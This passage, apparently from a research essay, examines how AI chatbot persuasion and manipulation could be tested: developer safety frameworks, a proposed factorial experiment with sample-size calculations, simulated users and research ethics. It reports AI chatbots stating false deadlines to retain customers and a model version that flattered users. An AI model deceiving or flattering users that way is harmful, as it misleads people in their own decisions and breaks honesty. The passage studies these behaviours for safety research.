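The answers would need careful interpretation, because some people stick to a decision to avoid looking foolish, and others reject a good argument because they resent whoever made it. A comparison group that hears about the chatbot's aim before the conversation would help, since nobody in it has a decision to defend yet. Wardle and colleagues recommend finding out before and during a conversation what users think a chatbot is. Telling participants its aim would reveal little if they had guessed it all along.

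### Field trials and incident reconstruction

Testing the network account requires studying chatbots where people actually encounter them. The eight-week trial of a chatbot with secret instructions about basic income comes closest, because its users chose their own topics. Such a trial has to count everyone the system was meant to reach, including voters who never reply and customers who close the chat window. Otherwise it measures persuasion only among people who were willing to talk. It also has to track what users tell one another, which a study of separate conversations misses.

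Investigators can reconstruct some failures of a network that are discovered only afterwards. The audiobook company could rerun the woman's conversation a thousand times with the same model, system prompt and account details. If 120 of the replies contained a false deadline, the company could remove the instruction to keep customers and count again, then restore the instruction and try another developer's model. These tests expose nobody to manipulation and cost little. They can show what caused the model to state a false deadline, but not whether the deadline caused the woman to stay.

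OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to finding the root cause, scope and impact of safety incidents. But a developer doesn't normally have its client's web pages and sales figures, and the client can't see how the developer trained the model, so they would have to work together to reconstruct what happened.

### What developers have promised to test

Developers still largely decide which of these tests a new model gets, and the largest developers publish frameworks listing the dangers they check for. In December 2023 OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four risks it would track, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It graded each on a scale from low to critical.

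On 15 April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks it tracks. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company would no longer specifically evaluate persuasive ability, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk.

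Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators rather than as a core risk. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among the subjects it would continue to research.

OpenAI's criteria suit persuasion badly, since opinions usually change slowly and can change back. But the timing was unfortunate, because nine days later the company began releasing the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. The old tests would probably have missed the flattery. In two that Kowal and colleagues describe, one model tried to persuade another to donate money or say a particular word, which has little to do with flattering users.

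Persuasion has since returned to OpenAI's commitments, at least on paper. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the EU's code of practice and a Californian law on frontier AI. The framework covers harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. For the last three, OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be and defines tiers of capability. Its approach to manipulation "remains exploratory" and has no tiers. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation risks better than testing beforehand. The Preparedness Framework, which does not cover persuasion, remains the basis of the company's own approach.

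Google moved in the other direction in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a threshold beyond which a model could do severe harm unless the company took precautions. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" where the stakes are high. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps this level and requires an assessment before a new frontier model's first release. It also adds lower levels that give earlier warning of some other risks, but none for manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) calls Google's level exploratory too.

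OpenAI has a point about monitoring, because a test before release cannot include the audience a deployer will find. But monitoring covers only conversations, so it can count attempts at persuasion but not show what users went on to decide, and it starts only when real people are already talking to the model. Both companies also concentrate on outsiders who misuse a model, but a model can learn to flatter without any misuse if its developer rewarded approval.

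### One experiment for all the accounts

Researchers could compare the accounts directly by varying several suspects at once. Suppose they give a large number of people a free audiobook subscription for a few months and then let each choose between extending it and taking the cost in cash. Before choosing, everyone talks to a chatbot. The researchers assign three things at random:

- **Model tuning.** Half the participants get a model with extra training on users' approval, and half get the same model without it.
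- **System prompt.** Half the chatbots have an instruction to keep the customer, and half have an instruction to help the customer decide.
- **What the user is told.** Half the participants read beforehand that the company earns more if they stay. This is true whichever prompt the chatbot has, so the notice can be the same for everyone who gets it.

These choices produce eight groups. A ninth group reads a page of facts about the subscription and talks to nobody. Participants rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they agree that they should stay, make their choice, and rate their agreement again after the researchers explain everything.

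| Result | Account it favours |
|---|---|
| The instruction to keep customers raises ratings by much the same amount in every group | Deployer |
| The extra training does so | Developer |
| The chatbot with neither still uses pressure, and moves people more than the page of facts | Model |
| New readers who see only the replies, with the source hidden, move as far as the original users | Message |
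| The notice, or people's own circumstances, makes most of the difference | User |
| The effect of one factor depends on the others | Network |

Several of these results could occur together, and some would need further work. For example, the readers in the fourth row should have the same number of unused credits as the original users, or the replies will not fit those readers.

The last row concerns what statisticians call an interaction. If the extra training adds 2 points, the instruction adds 3, and together they add 5, each company has its own effect, which an investigator can study separately. If together they add 9, the extra 4 points come from the combination. Bennett's claim that an assemblage does something different from the sum of its parts is a claim that such interactions exist, since without them a network would be only a list of separate persuaders. The invented figures behind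 the Shapley calculation also included an interaction.

### How many people it would take

Interactions are much harder to detect than the effects of single factors. Suppose people's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of 2 percentage points (80% power) with the common 5% two-sided test. The effect must then be about 2.8 times its standard error, the typical amount by which chance throws off an estimate.

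For two groups of *n* people each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 20 × √(2/*n*). Setting 2.8 times this equal to 2 gives an *n* of about 1,570, or 3,140 people in all. The same 3,140 people are enough for all three factors, because each factor splits the whole sample in half in a different way.

The interaction is the difference between the instruction's effect among people with the tuned model and its effect among people with the untuned model. Each effect is estimated from only half the sample, which makes its standard error √2 times as large, and subtracting one estimate from the other multiplies the error by √2 again, so the standard error doubles. Since it shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, the researchers need four times as many people, about 12,560. To find out whether the interaction changes by 2 points when users see the notice,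 they would need about 50,000. Neither number includes the additional group that only reads the facts.

| What the researchers want to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| A 2-point effect of one factor | 3,140 |
| A 2-point interaction between two factors | 12,560 |
| A 2-point interaction among all three | 50,240 |

Participants could also give a rating before the conversation. If the final ratings have a spread of 20 points and a correlation of 0.7 with the first ratings, adjusting for the first ratings would roughly halve these sample sizes. Even the largest could be feasible, since researchers have already had more than 42,000 people discuss politics with language models.

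An experiment with 3,140 people would miss a real 2-point interaction between prompt and model about seven times in ten. Experiments of ordinary size can therefore show that a prompt or a model matters but fail to detect how the two combine. Someone who reads only such experiments may conclude that persuasion has a single source.

An interaction would not settle the matter in favour of the network, though. People who already rate staying at 95 have little room to move up, so two strong influences may appear to weaken each other merely because the scale ends at 100. The result also depends on the prompt and model. Recruiting more participants won't fix that, but testing several prompts and models would.

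### Simulated users, short conversations and real people

Simulated users are poor substitutes for people when the question is who changes their mind, although they would make 12,560 conversations cheap to run. Moore and colleagues had a language model rate how human real and simulated users seemed, from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80, and ordinary language models simulating users scored about 64. A more elaborate simulator, which tracked connected beliefs and updated them after each message, scored 81. The choice of simulator also changed which models appeared most persuasive, so a developer could improve its product's safety ranking just by changing the simulated audience.

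Simulations are more useful for counting attempts, though they can mislead there too. Akbulut and colleagues found higher rates of manipulative tactics in simulated conversations than in real conversations, probably because simulated people behave differently from real people.

Short conversations leave out most of what happens in a long relationship with a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges, and APE normally allows three. When Kowal and colleagues extended some conversations to ten, the models made fewer attempts to persuade as the conversations drifted off topic. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year may trust it in a way that someone who first meets it in an experiment would not. Researchers could follow willing users for months, but the records would contain a lot of private information, as Wardle and colleagues warn.

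The ethical limit is the hardest to overcome, because the most serious harms are the ones researchers must not cause. Akbulut and colleagues write that inducing real harm in an experiment is indefensible. They therefore used invented supplements, funds and charities, and stopped participants from leaving the page to check whether the charities existed. They had to deceive people to study manipulation, and they explained the deception afterwards. The Zurich researchers ran a more realistic test on Reddit, but only by never asking for consent.

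Consent in advance solves part of the problem. Participants can agree to read material that may be partly false without knowing which parts are, though the warning may put them on their guard. Advance consent does little for children or for people in despair, who are often most at risk. King says Google is still working out how to study deeply held personal beliefs ethically. Explaining the deception afterwards may not undo the harm, and Wardle and colleagues point out that people who resist a chatbot's arguments may end up holding their false beliefs more firmly than before.

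Another approach is to experiment with protecting people instead of manipulating them. A company that already tells its chatbot to retain customers could remove that instruction for a random half of them and compare what the two halves decide. Nobody would face more pressure than before. But the company could justify leaving the instruction in place for the other half only while it honestly didn't know whether the instruction did harm.
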